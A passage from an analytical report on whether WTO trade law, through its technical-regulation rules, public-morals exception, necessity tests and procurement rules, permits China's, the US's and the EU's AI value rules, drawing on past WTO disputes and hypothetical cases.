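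Ko sees another possible conflict over trade secrets. In some cases, an outside assessor can demand access to a trained model and its parameters, which companies often keep confidential. The TBT Agreement requires governments to protect such information during an assessment. The conflict is limited because, according to Ko, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, other than biometric ones, assess their own products. A company that sells grading software to European schools, for example, would not normally have to show its model to an outside assessor.

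### When a recommended standard is mandatory in effect

A technical regulation and a standard can contain the same product requirements. *Technical Regulations and Standards under the WTO Agreement* (Davies, 2014) explains that the distinction depends on the phrase "with which compliance is mandatory". The WTO's explanation in Weiler and colleagues makes this sound simple: companies may still sell an import that fails a standard, but not one that fails a technical regulation.

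The dispute *US – Tuna II* showed that the distinction is less simple. Mexico challenged the American conditions for labelling tuna as "dolphin-safe". An act of Congress and several federal regulations set those conditions, according to the WTO's summary of the dispute. The United States argued that compliance was voluntary because companies could lawfully sell tuna without the label, and one of the three panel members agreed.

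In 2012 the Appellate Body held that the conditions were a technical regulation because the government had set a single legal definition of "dolphin-safe" and prohibited any other claim about dolphin safety on tuna that did not meet that definition. Sellers could still sell tuna without mentioning dolphins, but they could not advertise that it met a different dolphin-safety standard.

There is a good argument that China's recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is also mandatory in effect. A company could sell unlabelled tuna, but many chatbot providers must complete the filing procedure that the standard supports. If officials accept only models that pass the standard's tests, these providers have less choice than the tuna seller had.

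China would have a reasonable defence if officials also accepted other evidence of compliance. The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures*, and the standard could then be a convenient but optional way to show compliance, like the European toaster standard. How officials behave would therefore matter more than the label "recommended". NetEase's advice to developers suggests that officials treat the standard as a minimum, but this is weak evidence because the company profits from such advice. A complainant would probably challenge the measures, the filing procedure and the standard together, so that China could not defend each one separately.

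The argument would still fail under the TBT Agreement if the chatbot were a service, and the Chinese measures describe it as one. The complainant would have a better case if the product were a good, such as an imported car with a built-in voice assistant that answers questions about history.

### Rules for the government's own purchases

Article 1.4 of the TBT Agreement exempts purchasing specifications that government bodies prepare for their own production or consumption. The 1979 code that preceded the agreement already contained this exemption. The GATT and the GATS also exempt government purchases from their main duties, unless the government buys for commercial resale.

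The American truth-seeking and neutrality principles fall within the exclusion as long as they apply only to what federal agencies buy for their own use. The TBT Agreement then does not require the United States to show that the principles are necessary. On the wording of Article 1.4, this remains true even if a developer finds a separate federal version too expensive and changes its model for every customer. But the exclusion would not cover a rule for private sales, so the other three questions would become relevant if the Federal Trade Commission required every chatbot on the American market to be ideologically neutral.

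Government purchases fall under a separate treaty, the Government Procurement Agreement, which binds only the WTO members that have joined it. The United States and the EU have joined, but China has not. Each party specifies the agencies, goods and services it covers and the minimum contract values. For covered purchases, a party may not discriminate against suppliers from other parties or write technical specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

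These specifications can cover goods or services, including production methods, which avoids much of the uncertainty that arises under the TBT Agreement. A requirement that a model answer without ideological bias could count as a specification of service quality. Suppose an American agency rejected a French model because its developer had adjusted the answers to comply with EU law. If the agreement covered the contract, the developer could challenge the decision before an American review body, and the EU could bring a WTO case. A Chinese developer would have neither right under the agreement. The United States could still invoke exceptions, including those for public morals and national security.

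### The three national rules compared

In the table, "disputed" means that lawyers disagree on the point or describe it as unsettled. "Untested" means that there are good arguments on both sides but no ruling on a comparable AI rule.

| Question | China's chatbot rules | US neutrality principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the AI a good or a service? | Usually a service; disputed if a car or toy contains the chatbot | Can be either, and the Government Procurement Agreement can cover both | A good inside a machine, usually a service over the internet; disputed for mixed products |
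| Is the rule a technical regulation? | Untested: the pass marks are precise, but the values may not be "objectively definable" | Not decisive, because Article 1.4 excludes purchasing specifications | Disputed: Ko and Soprana think so, da Fonseca Azevedo has doubts |
| Is compliance mandatory? | Yes for the *Interim Measures*; untested for the recommended standard | Only for companies that want federal contracts | Yes |
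| Is it government purchasing? | No | Yes | No, although the act also covers systems that public bodies use |
| Which treaty is most relevant? | GATS, or the TBT Agreement and GATT for goods | Government Procurement Agreement, for covered contracts | TBT Agreement and GATT for goods, GATS for services |

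## Public morals as a reason for restricting trade

A government that breaks a rule of the GATT or the GATS can still win the dispute if an exception covers its conduct. For value rules, the obvious exception is the one for public morals, which appears in both treaties. It excuses an otherwise unlawful trade barrier if the barrier is necessary to protect public morals. The GATS clause also covers public order, but only where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

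The GATT clause dates from 1947, but its scope was unclear for more than fifty years. Offor and Walter recount in *GATT Article XX(a) Permits Otherwise Trade-Restrictive Animal Welfare Measures* that the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz searched the negotiating records for its meaning and found little. Moral exceptions in other trade treaties mentioned narcotics, pornography and lottery tickets. The first WTO rulings on public morals came in 2004 and 2005, in a dispute about online gambling.

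### What the government has to show

The panel in that dispute, *US – Gambling*, defined public morals as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct", whether the community upholds them itself or someone else does so on its behalf. It accepted that these standards vary over time and between places with social, cultural, ethical and religious values. It therefore concluded that WTO members should have "some scope" to define public morals for their own territories. A later panel applied the same definition to the GATT.

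A government that invokes the exception must get through three steps:

- Morals: the measure addresses a concern about public morals.
- Necessity: the measure is necessary to protect them.
- Even application: the government does not apply the measure so as to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to disguise a restriction on trade. Lawyers call this clause the chapeau, French for "hat", because it stands above the list of exceptions.

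Necessity is the most technical of these. The WTO appeal report in *US – Gambling* places "necessary" much closer to "indispensable" than to merely helpful. A panel considers how important the interest is, how much the measure contributes to protecting it and how much the measure restricts trade. The defending government does not have to rule out every less restrictive measure, only those the complaining country proposes. It must show that a proposed measure is not reasonably available, for example because it would cost too much or protect morals less well than the government wants. The government chooses the level of protection, so the complaining country cannot win by arguing that a little more fraud would be tolerable.

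WTO rulings under the chapeau have concentrated on discrimination. According to Vidigal and Donoghue's *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality* (2025), the rulings have never substantively examined the ban on disguised restrictions. It is therefore unclear whether that ban would prohibit a value rule that treats all countries alike but that a government adopted mainly to help its own AI companies.

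### Online gambling in the United States

The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda had built up a large online gambling industry by the late 1990s. Antigua said the industry brought in more than a tenth of its national income in 1999. US law prohibited Antiguan companies from taking bets from customers in the United States, and Antigua took the matter to the WTO in 2003. It also challenged eight state laws, but the Appellate Body found too little evidence against them, according to the chronology in the US trade representative's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, so only three federal statutes remained in dispute.

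The United States had promised to open the sector, so it needed the exception. It easily met the public morals requirement. Congressional reports and testimony showed that the statutes addressed money laundering, fraud, and gambling by children and addicts, and the panel accepted these as matters of public morals or public order.

The panel nevertheless found the ban unnecessary, because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua about milder solutions. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in April 2005, reasoning that a panel cannot compare negotiations with a ban because their result is uncertain. Antigua had proposed no other alternative that the panel considered relevant, so the ban passed the necessity test.

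The defence failed on horse racing. The Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies accept bets on races across state lines by telephone or over the internet. The United States replied that this civil statute did not repeal the criminal bans. But it had argued that its laws did not discriminate at all, and the final finding in the WTO report was that it had not shown this for horse-race betting. Antigua also named American betting companies that prosecutors had left alone. The Appellate Body gave this little weight because a handful of cases could not show discrimination without evidence about the number of suppliers and the general pattern of enforcement.

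The United States could have complied by opening horse-race betting to Antiguan companies or by closing it to American ones. It did neither, and in 2007 announced it would withdraw its promise to open the gambling sector. WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending protection for American intellectual property worth $21 million a year. IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) explains that Antigua traded too little with the United States to retaliate in other areas without hurting itself. By 2014 Antigua had received no payment. Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025) describes its hopes of a settlement as fading, and Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026) reported in August that the United States still refused to pay. A small country therefore cannot count on gaining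 market access, even with a good case against a large country's value rule.

### Imported books and films in China

*China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* came closer to the subject of chatbots. China allowed only selected state-owned companies to import books, newspapers, recordings and films, and these companies screened the material for content that Chinese law prohibited. China had promised when it joined the WTO to let companies in general import most goods. In 2007 the United States complained that the import rules broke this promise.

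China argued that screening content protected public morals and that it could trust only approved importers to do the screening. The United States did not dispute China's right to review content. The panel assumed, without deciding, that the prohibited material could harm public morals in China. The dispute was therefore almost entirely about who could import books rather than which books China could refuse.

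In December 2009 the Appellate Body ruled against China on necessity. China had not shown that state ownership made an importer better at screening. The United States had also proposed an alternative in which the Chinese government would review all the content itself and let other companies import it. China objected that this would be burdensome but did not prove that the burden would be excessive.

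China then opened parts of the import business and kept its censorship. The dispute over films continued until 2012, when the two governments agreed that China would raise the number of foreign films it admitted each year in return for a share of ticket sales from 20 to 34. American studios gained from the case, but Chinese audiences still had no right to see anything the censors rejected.

### Seal products in the European Union

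The European Union banned the sale of most seal products in 2009. The law's preamble refers to the pain, distress and fear that seals suffer when hunters kill and skin them. Canada and Norway, which have commercial seal hunts, challenged the ban. The law fell outside the TBT Agreement's rules on product characteristics, so the outcome depended on whether the GATT's public morals exception covered it.

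The panel in *EC – Seal Products* asked whether the concern about seals existed in European society, and whether it was a moral concern by the EU's own scale of values. According to *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a study of AI and WTO law, the panel's evidence included the text and history of the law, the domestic laws of some EU countries, recommendations from international organisations and, to a limited extent, a public survey. The panel concluded that animal welfare was a moral issue in the EU, and the Appellate Body agreed in 2014. Canada objected that Europeans tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and in other hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a country may choose different levels of protection for similar moral concerns.

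The ban also passed the necessity test. Canada and Norway had proposed that the EU instead admit products from seals certified as humanely killed. But inspectors would have found it very hard to check how hunters killed seals on remote sea ice.

The EU lost because of an exception for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Indigenous hunters can cause seals the same suffering as commercial hunters, and the EU did not explain how the exception fitted its moral aim. The exception's criteria were vague enough that some essentially commercial hunts might have qualified. Inuit in Greenland benefited from the exception while Inuit in Canada hardly did, and the EU had made less effort to help the Canadian Inuit use it.

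In 2015 the EU kept its seal ban but tightened the exception for indigenous hunts and abolished the one for hunts that manage fish stocks. Offor and Walter reviewed eleven scholarly articles about the ruling and concluded that the EU could defend other carefully designed trade restrictions for animal welfare. They work for Eurogroup for Animals, which campaigns for such restrictions, but the survival of the seal ban supports their conclusion.

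### American tariffs on Chinese goods

In 2018 the United States imposed extra tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods. When China complained, the United States defended the tariffs as necessary to protect public morals. It accused China of stealing American technology and trade secrets, or forcing companies to hand them over, and said this offended American standards of right and wrong.

The panel in *US – Tariff Measures* accepted in September 2020 that norms against theft and extortion could be public morals. But it found that the United States had not adequately explained how tariffs on the goods it chose protected those morals. The United States had taxed many products that it did not tie to any stolen technology, and had exempted others for economic reasons, such as the effect on American buyers. It therefore failed to show that the tariffs were necessary, so the panel did not need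 to examine discrimination under the chapeau.

The United States appealed in October 2020 to an Appellate Body that had too few members to hear the case, so the ruling never became binding. The last member's term ended the following month, and all the seats are still empty. In April 2026, the EU complained that WTO members had lacked guaranteed access to binding dispute settlement since December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting*, 2026). Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* attributes the deadlock to an American blockade. A government that lost a case over an AI value rule today could also appeal to keep the ruling from becoming binding, unless it had agreed to another form of appeal.

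### Whether trade law must accept every AI value rule

The deference in these rulings suggests a simple defence for any AI value rule:

1. Each nation defines its own public morals.
2. AI value rules express national morals.
3. Trade law must therefore accept every AI value rule.

The first premise is largely true. Panels have accepted a wide range of concerns as moral, including money laundering in Colombia and unequal access to digital technology in Brazil. But "some scope" is not unlimited, and the *Seal Products* panel still checked that the concern existed. A government that invented a moral tradition for a lawsuit might struggle to find laws or debates as evidence of it.

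The second premise is true of many provisions in value rules, but not all. China's list of 31 risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, which the government can plausibly present as a moral or public order concern, but it also includes infringing intellectual property. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, but it also requires providers to keep logs. A government could defend the logging requirement as a way of enforcing a moral rule, but it would have to explain the connection. In *US – Tariff Measures*, the panel rejected the United States' public morals defence because it had not adequately explained how its tariffs contributed to its moral objective.

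Even if both premises were entirely true, the conclusion would not follow, because a moral aim satisfies only the morals step. China failed the necessity step even though its aim was assumed to be moral. The United States, in the gambling case, and the EU, in the seal case, passed the morals and necessity steps but failed the requirement to apply their measures evenly.

Trade tribunals generally accept that a nation holds a value and wants a high level of protection for it, but they examine the means it uses. None of the four rulings required the losing government to change its moral views. China could go on reviewing content, the EU could go on banning seal products, and the United States could have gone on banning online gambling if it had treated domestic betting on horses the same way. This is reassuring for countries that want to keep different values, but less so for a company that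 wants to sell one chatbot everywhere, because winning a case may remove an unfair licensing rule and leave the incompatible content rule in place.

### Pretexts, evidence and human rights

Critics worry that under such a broad definition, a government that wants to protect its own AI companies could call almost any trade barrier a moral safeguard. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* considers such abuse unlikely to succeed, because a protectionist measure would have trouble meeting the necessity test and the chapeau. The record partly supports this. In 2017, Offor and Walter counted only one WTO dispute in which any of the GATT's general exceptions had justified an otherwise unlawful measure, although they add that many measures covered by the exceptions never face a challenge.

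The safeguards work best against visible favouritism, such as the special treatment of American horse-race betting. They are weaker against a rule that is worded the same for everyone but is easier for domestic companies to satisfy. A Chinese developer, for example, probably knows better than a French one which answers about Chinese history will satisfy an official. A panel would find it hard to tell whether this advantage is a side effect of a rule adopted in good faith or part of the reason for adopting it.

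Other critics object to the kind of proof panels request. In *Too much Zeal on Seals?*, Herwig (2015) criticises the *Seal Products* panel's definition of public morals as "unduly empiricist", meaning that it depends too much on what people happen to believe. Herwig argues that moral philosophy should inform the content of public morals. On this view, a panel should ask whether a standard has the features of a moral standard, and a prejudice would not qualify merely because it was popular.

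Herwig's criticism has merit, because a survey can show that people share a view without showing that the view is moral. But under the philosophical approach, three trade adjudicators in Geneva would decide which of a nation's convictions deserve to count as moral, and governments that disagree about values would be unlikely to trust the result. The factual inquiry is also less demanding than the criticism suggests, because the Appellate Body held that a panel does not need to identify the exact content of the moral standard or a specific risk to it.

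That light standard of proof helps governments whose citizens cannot speak freely. The *US – Gambling* definition includes standards maintained "on behalf of" a community, so a government can rely on its own laws and official statements. China could cite two decades of documents on socialist values, and a panel would have no good way to find out how many Chinese users want a chatbot to discuss Tiananmen Square.

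The most serious objection is that the exception may shelter rules that violate human rights. In *China – Publications*, nobody asked the panel to decide whether the censorship was legitimate. Defenders of the system reply that the exception only excuses a breach of trade law, so a government that suppresses lawful speech can still violate a human rights treaty, and other bodies can rule on that. This is correct but not very reassuring, because human rights bodies have no equivalent of trade retaliation, and China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights.

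Countries can also use the exception to oppose abuses. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* argues that the exception could justify trade sanctions on AI used for racial profiling or surveillance of minorities, if the sanctioning country's concern is genuine. Targeting conduct abroad in this way is more contentious than regulating what citizens see at home. In the 1990s, two panels rejected American import bans that aimed to change how foreign fleets caught tuna. Vidigal and Donoghue show that the Appellate Body later stopped treating the location of the conduct as an obstacle and mainly examined whether measures were discriminatory. The seal ban, too, concerned hunts in other countries. Vidigal and Donoghue also describe a backlash, especially from developing countries, against EU laws that regulate production abroad. A rule about how foreign companies train their models could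 meet the same resistance.

### Crash decisions in automated cars

If an automated car cannot avoid a fatal collision, its software may determine who dies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked the public about such imaginary cases in an online survey called the Moral Machine. They collected around 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Some preferences were common worldwide, but their strength varied by region. People in East Asian countries such as China and Japan were less inclined than North Americans and Europeans to save the young at the expense of the old.

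A German government ethics commission rejected any distinction between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. A German law of 2021 then required that automated cars not weigh human lives by personal characteristics. If another country required cars to spare the older of two pedestrians, a German manufacturer would need different software for that market, because the two rules would contradict each other. If that country's rule put imported cars at an unlawful disadvantage, the country could defend it as a protection of public morals.

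The country would probably pass the morals step. The Moral Machine results would be only weak evidence, because the participants were volunteers answering hypothetical questions, and a weaker preference for saving the young is not the same as a demand to save the old. Laws, parliamentary debates and official statements about respect for the elderly would be better evidence.

Necessity would be harder to show. The rule protects morals only if a car can judge pedestrians' ages in a fraction of a second and inspectors can check whether it follows the rule. If the country demanded source code and training data from every manufacturer and excluded those that refused, it would restrict trade severely and might achieve little, because even with full access inspectors may not be able to tell how a neural network will behave. Germany could propose that inspectors instead run the car through thousands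 of simulated crashes and record whom it hits. The importing country would then have to explain why this was not good enough.

But Germany could not propose that cars treat everyone alike, because that rule, though less restrictive, would abandon the value the original rule exists to protect. As in *China – Publications*, the importing country could probably keep its moral preference but might have to drop its demand for source code. It would also have to apply the rule evenly. If it exempted a domestic fleet of robot taxis, for instance, it would need a reason connected with respect for the elderly.

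The Moral Machine also asked people to choose between victims of high and low social status. A law that required cars to spare the executive and hit the homeless person would offend most conceptions of human rights, yet the *US – Gambling* definition does not clearly exclude it. A panel could demand convincing evidence that the society held this standard, or object to the means used to uphold it, but under the existing rulings it would struggle to reject the value itself as wrong.

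### China's content rule for chatbots

China would need the public morals exception for its chatbot rules only if they broke a GATS commitment or, for a chatbot inside an imported product, a GATT rule. It could then cite its official documents on socialist core values and a dispute in which even the United States did not challenge China's right to review content. For items such as terrorism, it could also invoke public order. A panel deciding whether the rules protect public morals would be unlikely to reject all of them.

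The required tests plausibly contribute to the aim, since a model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions will spread less forbidden content than one that answers them all. A complainant might propose that China let chatbots answer freely and punish users who spread harmful material. China could reply that punishment comes only after the harm, and so protects the public less than China has chosen to. It would give the same reply to a proposal for warning labels on sensitive answers.

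A complainant would do better to attack restrictions on who may offer a chatbot. If officials accepted filings only from Chinese-owned companies, China would have to explain why a foreign company whose model passed the same tests was more dangerous to public morals. It lost a similar argument about state-owned importers. China's position on testing is stronger than it was in 2009, because the authorities now run their own tests on the models as well as relying on the companies.

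Unequal enforcement would be harder to prove. Provincial officials reportedly demand more than the standard requires, and they could demand still more from foreign companies. But *US – Gambling* shows that a few anecdotes would not be enough. A complainant would want to know how many domestic and foreign companies applied, how many failed and why, but a public list of successful filings does not include this.

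### The EU's ban on emotion inference in schools

The EU's ban on AI that infers students' emotions has a clearer moral basis than many technical provisions of the AI Act. The act's recitals cite the unequal power between schools and students, the intrusiveness of the technology and the risk of discrimination. They also raise doubts about whether software can read emotions reliably, because people express them differently across cultures and situations. If the ban broke an EU promise to open its online tutoring market, the EU could cite these passages in its defense, much as it cited the preamble of its seal law.

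A complete ban contributes to keeping such software out of classrooms. An exporting country might propose that schools instead use it only with the consent of students and their parents. The EU could answer that a student who depends on the school for grades is not really free to refuse. Another alternative would be a minimum accuracy standard, but it would address only the doubts about reliability, and more accurate software could be even more intrusive.

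The exceptions for medical and safety reasons need more attention because the EU lost the seal case over an exception. The medical exception fits the ban's moral aim, since a tool that detects distress in a student who cannot speak helps the person the ban protects. The safety exception is riskier if officials interpret it broadly. A school might describe constant monitoring for signs of aggression as a safety measure, even though it would intrude on students as much as the banned software.

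Neither exception favours a particular country as written, whereas the seal ban's exception for indigenous hunts mainly benefited Greenland. A complainant would need evidence such as regulators accepting European suppliers' safety claims while rejecting those of foreign suppliers. It could also point out that shops are allowed to use similar software on their customers. But the EU can protect students more strictly than shoppers, just as it could ban seal products without closing its slaughterhouses.

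## When a value rule discriminates or restricts trade too much

The TBT Agreement has no public morals exception like those in the GATT and the GATS, so if a value rule is a technical regulation, the government has to defend it under two of the treaty's ordinary duties. Article 2.1 forbids discrimination against imports, whether in favour of domestic products or those of another country, and Article 2.2 forbids unnecessary restrictions on trade.

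A rule can pass one test and fail the other. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, and Indonesia, which makes clove cigarettes, complained. The WTO panel found no breach of Article 2.2, because Indonesia had not shown that the ban was stricter than necessary to reduce youth smoking. The United States still lost under Article 2.1 because of the exemption.

### How panels test for discrimination

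Under Article 2.1, a panel asks four questions:

1. Is the rule a technical regulation?
2. Are the imported and domestic products "like" each other?
3. Does the rule worsen the competitive position of the imports, as a group, compared with the like domestic products?
4. If so, does the harm stem exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction?

The fourth question comes from the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2012), not from the treaty's text. Technical regulations by their nature distinguish between products, so almost any of them will hurt some imports. Article 2.2 permits necessary obstacles to trade, so it would have no purpose if all such harm were unlawful.

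The Appellate Body decided likeness by asking whether the products compete. Clove and menthol cigarettes both satisfy a nicotine addiction and offer a pleasant taste and smell, and enough smokers would substitute one for the other. The Appellate Body thought the panel was mistaken to put more weight on the purpose of the American law. Broude and Levy (2014) describe the result as a division of labour, in which competition determines whether products are like and the regulator's purpose matters only when a panel compares their treatment.

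A government therefore cannot avoid Article 2.1 just by declaring that a talking doll with the wrong values is a different product from one with the right values. If parents choose between the two dolls in the same shop, the dolls are probably "like products". The government's moral concern would count at this stage only if it affected competition between the dolls, for example because most parents refused to buy one of them.

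The law hurt Indonesia, which supplied virtually all the clove cigarettes that the United States imported. Menthol cigarettes, which the law allowed, had about 26% of the American market, and domestic factories made at least 94% of all cigarettes sold in the country. The law did not mention nationality, but most of the products it banned were Indonesian and most of the flavoured cigarettes it allowed were American.

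The remaining question was whether the United States had a good reason to treat menthol differently. Flavours attract young smokers because they mask the harshness of tobacco, and menthol does this too. The United States argued that a menthol ban would burden the health system with millions of smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument because these smokers were addicted to nicotine and could still buy regular cigarettes. But it accepted that a government may try to keep the costs of regulation down, as long as it does not do so by discriminating.

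According to a passage that Third World Network quotes, the Appellate Body did not rule out a US ban on clove cigarettes. The United States could have complied by banning menthol cigarettes as well. Instead, it kept both the clove ban and the menthol exemption, and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

### Calibration to risk

The American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna illustrate what a government must prove to justify treating products differently. Canners could not use the label on tuna caught by "setting on dolphins", or chasing and encircling dolphins to catch the tuna beneath them. Mexico's fleet relied on this method in the eastern tropical Pacific. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the rules put Mexican tuna at a disadvantage and that the United States had not shown that this disadvantage came only from a legitimate distinction, because the rules were strict about setting on dolphins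 but did much less about dolphins killed by other fishing methods in other oceans.

The United States revised its rules in 2013 and lost again in 2015. Coglianese and Sapir's *Risk and Regulatory Calibration* explains that the WTO Appellate Body still found the distinctions insufficiently calibrated to the risks that different fishing conditions posed to dolphins. The United States revised the rules again in 2016, and the Appellate Body accepted them in December 2018.

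To assess calibration, the panel first compares how dangerous each fishing method is to dolphins in each part of the ocean, then checks whether the labelling conditions differ in proportion to the danger. Setting on dolphins proved significantly more dangerous than other methods, so the United States could deny the label to tuna caught that way. It could also demand stricter certification and tracking from large net-fishing vessels in the eastern tropical Pacific, because that was the only region where crews set on dolphins consistently and systematically.

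The two countries also disagreed about how to measure the danger. The panels relied mainly on the harm to dolphins each time a crew set its nets. Mexico wanted them to also consider the total number of dolphins harmed and the effect on dolphin populations. The Appellate Body upheld the panels' choice because the relevant risk was that individual dolphins would be hurt or killed. A similar dispute could arise over a rule against biased AI. A regulator might measure the share of answers that are biased, the number of people who receive them or the effect on a whole minority group, and how products rank could depend on which measure it uses.

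Suppose a country requires an outside audit for classroom devices with cameras but lets makers of text-only devices certify their own products. Most camera devices are foreign, so foreign companies bear most of the cost. If inspectors found illegal emotion inference in 20 of 100 camera devices and 1 of 100 text-only devices, the stricter check would match the higher risk. If they found it in 10 of 100 devices in each group, the country would have trouble explaining why only camera devices need an audit.

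### Records that consumers never see

*US – COOL* concerned country-of-origin labels on meat. The United States required shops to say where the animals their beef and pork came from were born, raised and slaughtered. Farmers and meat packers had to track each animal's origin, and the cheapest way to do so was to use only American animals. Canadian and Mexican farmers lost business as a result.

Informing shoppers was a legitimate aim, but in 2012 the Appellate Body found that the rule breached Article 2.1. Producers had to record much more information than the labels gave shoppers. Some labels listed several countries without making clear what had happened in each, and meat in restaurants and many processed foods needed no label at all. The burden on foreign farmers was therefore out of proportion to what shoppers learned. The United States responded with more detailed labels, lost again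 in 2015 and repealed the requirement for beef and pork that December.

AI rules could easily repeat this mistake. A country might require the maker of a household robot to record the national origin of every document in its training data, but tell buyers only that the robot was "trained on international sources". A domestic company that trains on domestic text would have little to record, while a foreign company might have to trace millions of documents. The country would struggle to justify requiring such detailed records when buyers are told so little. It could either publish more of the information or collect less.

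### How panels test for necessity

Under Article 2.2, a panel identifies the rule's objective and asks whether it is legitimate. Much as under the public morals exception, it then weighs how much the rule contributes to that objective against how much it restricts trade. It also considers how serious the consequences would be if the objective were not met. Usually the panel also compares the rule with alternatives. An alternative counts against the rule only if it restricts trade less, contributes as much to the objective and is reasonably available.

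The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* (2020) places the burden of proof on the complaining country, whereas the exception leaves it with the defending government. Comparing the rule with alternatives may be unnecessary if it does not restrict trade, or if it restricts trade without contributing to its objective.

Since December 2012, Australia has required tobacco companies to sell their products in drab dark brown packs without logos and with brand names in a standard typeface. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged the law at the WTO and lost in 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost in 2020. The McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer's *The Australia – Plain Packaging Disputes at the WTO* (2021) describes the evidence in detail. The centre favours plain packaging and calls the outcome a major victory for public health, but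 its account of the main findings agrees with the WTO's summary.

The panel defined the objective as reducing the use of tobacco and exposure to it. It found that the law contributed to this objective and that failing to achieve it would have extremely grave consequences. It also found that the law restricted trade, because Australia imports all its tobacco products and a law that reduces smoking therefore reduces imports. The complainants had instead argued that plain packs shut out new brands, pushed smokers towards cheaper products and imposed compliance costs, but the panel found none of this proven.

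The complainants proposed four alternatives: a minimum purchasing age of 21, higher taxes, better anti-smoking campaigns and official screening of each pack design before sale. The panel rejected all four, reasoning that they would complement plain packaging rather than replace it. A tax, for example, makes cigarettes more expensive but does not make the pack less attractive. *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*, the WTO's one-page case summary, reports that the Appellate Body corrected part of this reasoning. Each alternative could also make a meaningful contribution to reducing smoking, so the panel was wrong to conclude that their contributions were not equivalent to that of plain packaging. The correction did not change the result, because the complainants had not shown that any alternative would restrict trade less. A tax that reduced smoking as much as plain packaging would also reduce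 imports as much.

This last argument helps Australia more than it would help most governments with AI value rules, because Australia wanted people to use less of the product. A government that bans emotion inference in schools usually doesn't object to schools buying tablets, so an exporter can more easily propose a rule that protects pupils equally well and lets more tablets in.

### Which values are legitimate objectives

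Article 2.2 lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety, animal and plant life and the environment as legitimate objectives. The list is open because it is introduced by the words "inter alia" ("among other things"). In *US – COOL*, for example, the Appellate Body accepted that informing consumers about origin is a legitimate objective, although it is not on the list. In its first tuna ruling, the Appellate Body had described a legitimate objective as lawful, justifiable or proper, and had said that other WTO treaties could provide guidance.

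Non-discrimination probably belongs on the list. China, the European Union and the United States all condemn discrimination, even if they define it differently. A government could also present non-discrimination as a matter of public morals, which the GATT recognises.

Human dignity has a similar claim, but it is so broad that a panel would look for a more specific aim behind it. A government that bans emotion inference in the name of dignity may want to stop schools from inferring children's emotions at all, or only from doing so without permission. The panel has to determine which aim the rule pursues, and its answer affects which alternatives count as good enough.

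Political order is the most doubtful of the three. The list already covers part of what governments mean by it. A rule against chatbots that help terrorists serves national security, and a rule against forged election notices prevents deception. But no listed objective comes close to protecting a government from criticism. China could argue that social stability is part of its public morals, and a panel might avoid the question by assuming the aim is legitimate and moving on to necessity, as the panel on imported books and films did.

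Herwig would make that harder by having moral philosophy inform legitimate objectives as well as public morals. Herwig also suggests that binding regulation of ethical standards is generally not about public morals. Under Herwig's approach, a rule against discrimination would probably fare better than a rule requiring respect for a political system, but governments would have the same reasons to distrust the result as under the public morals exception.

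### A ban on emotion inference, with numbers

Suppose a country bans the sale to schools of tablets with software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces. The tablets are goods, and the ban is a technical regulation.

An exporting country proposes that schools keep the tablets and let families opt out. The families of 60 of the 100 pupils do so. The opt-out restricts trade less and is easy to introduce, but 40 pupils remain exposed. If the importing country has chosen zero exposure as its goal, the opt-out does not achieve it.

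The exporter could cite the Appellate Body's correction in the tobacco case and say that the opt-out also makes a "meaningful contribution", but this would probably not be enough. In the tobacco case, the panel had no figures showing that taxes or a higher purchasing age would leave more people smoking than plain packs would, whereas here the difference is 40 pupils. In the first tuna ruling, the Appellate Body rejected Mexico's proposed alternative because it would have protected dolphins less.

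The exporter would do better to dispute the objective. If the country wants to prevent exposure without consent, and the 40 families freely agreed, the opt-out exposes nobody against their will. Australia and its opponents argued similarly over how to define the aim of plain packaging. A legislature that wants zero exposure should therefore say so in the law and explain why consent is not enough, for instance because pupils depend on the school for their grades.

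The ban covers tablets that contain the software even if it is switched off. The exporter might succeed with a different alternative, which is to admit tablets on which the manufacturer has permanently disabled the software and have inspectors test a sample. If the software stays disabled, no pupil is exposed to it and foreign companies can sell more tablets. To defend the ban, the country would then need evidence of a problem, such as schools reactivating the software.

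Now suppose the country bans only foreign tablets. Foreign companies supplied 70 of the 100 pupils, so the 30 with domestic tablets remain exposed. At first, this rule protects more pupils than the opt-out does, but it still breaches Article 2.1 because the domestic tablets read faces in the same way and the reason for the ban applies equally to them. Schools would probably replace the foreign tablets with domestic ones, and all 100 pupils could be exposed again.

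| Rule | Pupils exposed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | No trade dispute |
| Ban on all tablets with the software | 0 | Passes Article 2.1; passes Article 2.2 unless a less restrictive rule also achieves zero |
| Opt-out for families | 40 | Not a true alternative if the country has chosen zero exposure |
| Sale allowed if the software is permanently disabled | 0, if the lock works | A strong alternative to the full ban |
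| Ban on foreign tablets only | 30 at first, perhaps 100 later | Fails Article 2.1 |

Few governments would openly write the foreign-only ban. To avoid disrupting lessons, they might instead exempt every tablet that the education ministry approved before a certain date, when all of those tablets happen to be domestic. This would closely resemble the menthol exemption. A short transition period for all suppliers would also avoid disrupting lessons and be much easier to defend.

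### Evidence about values

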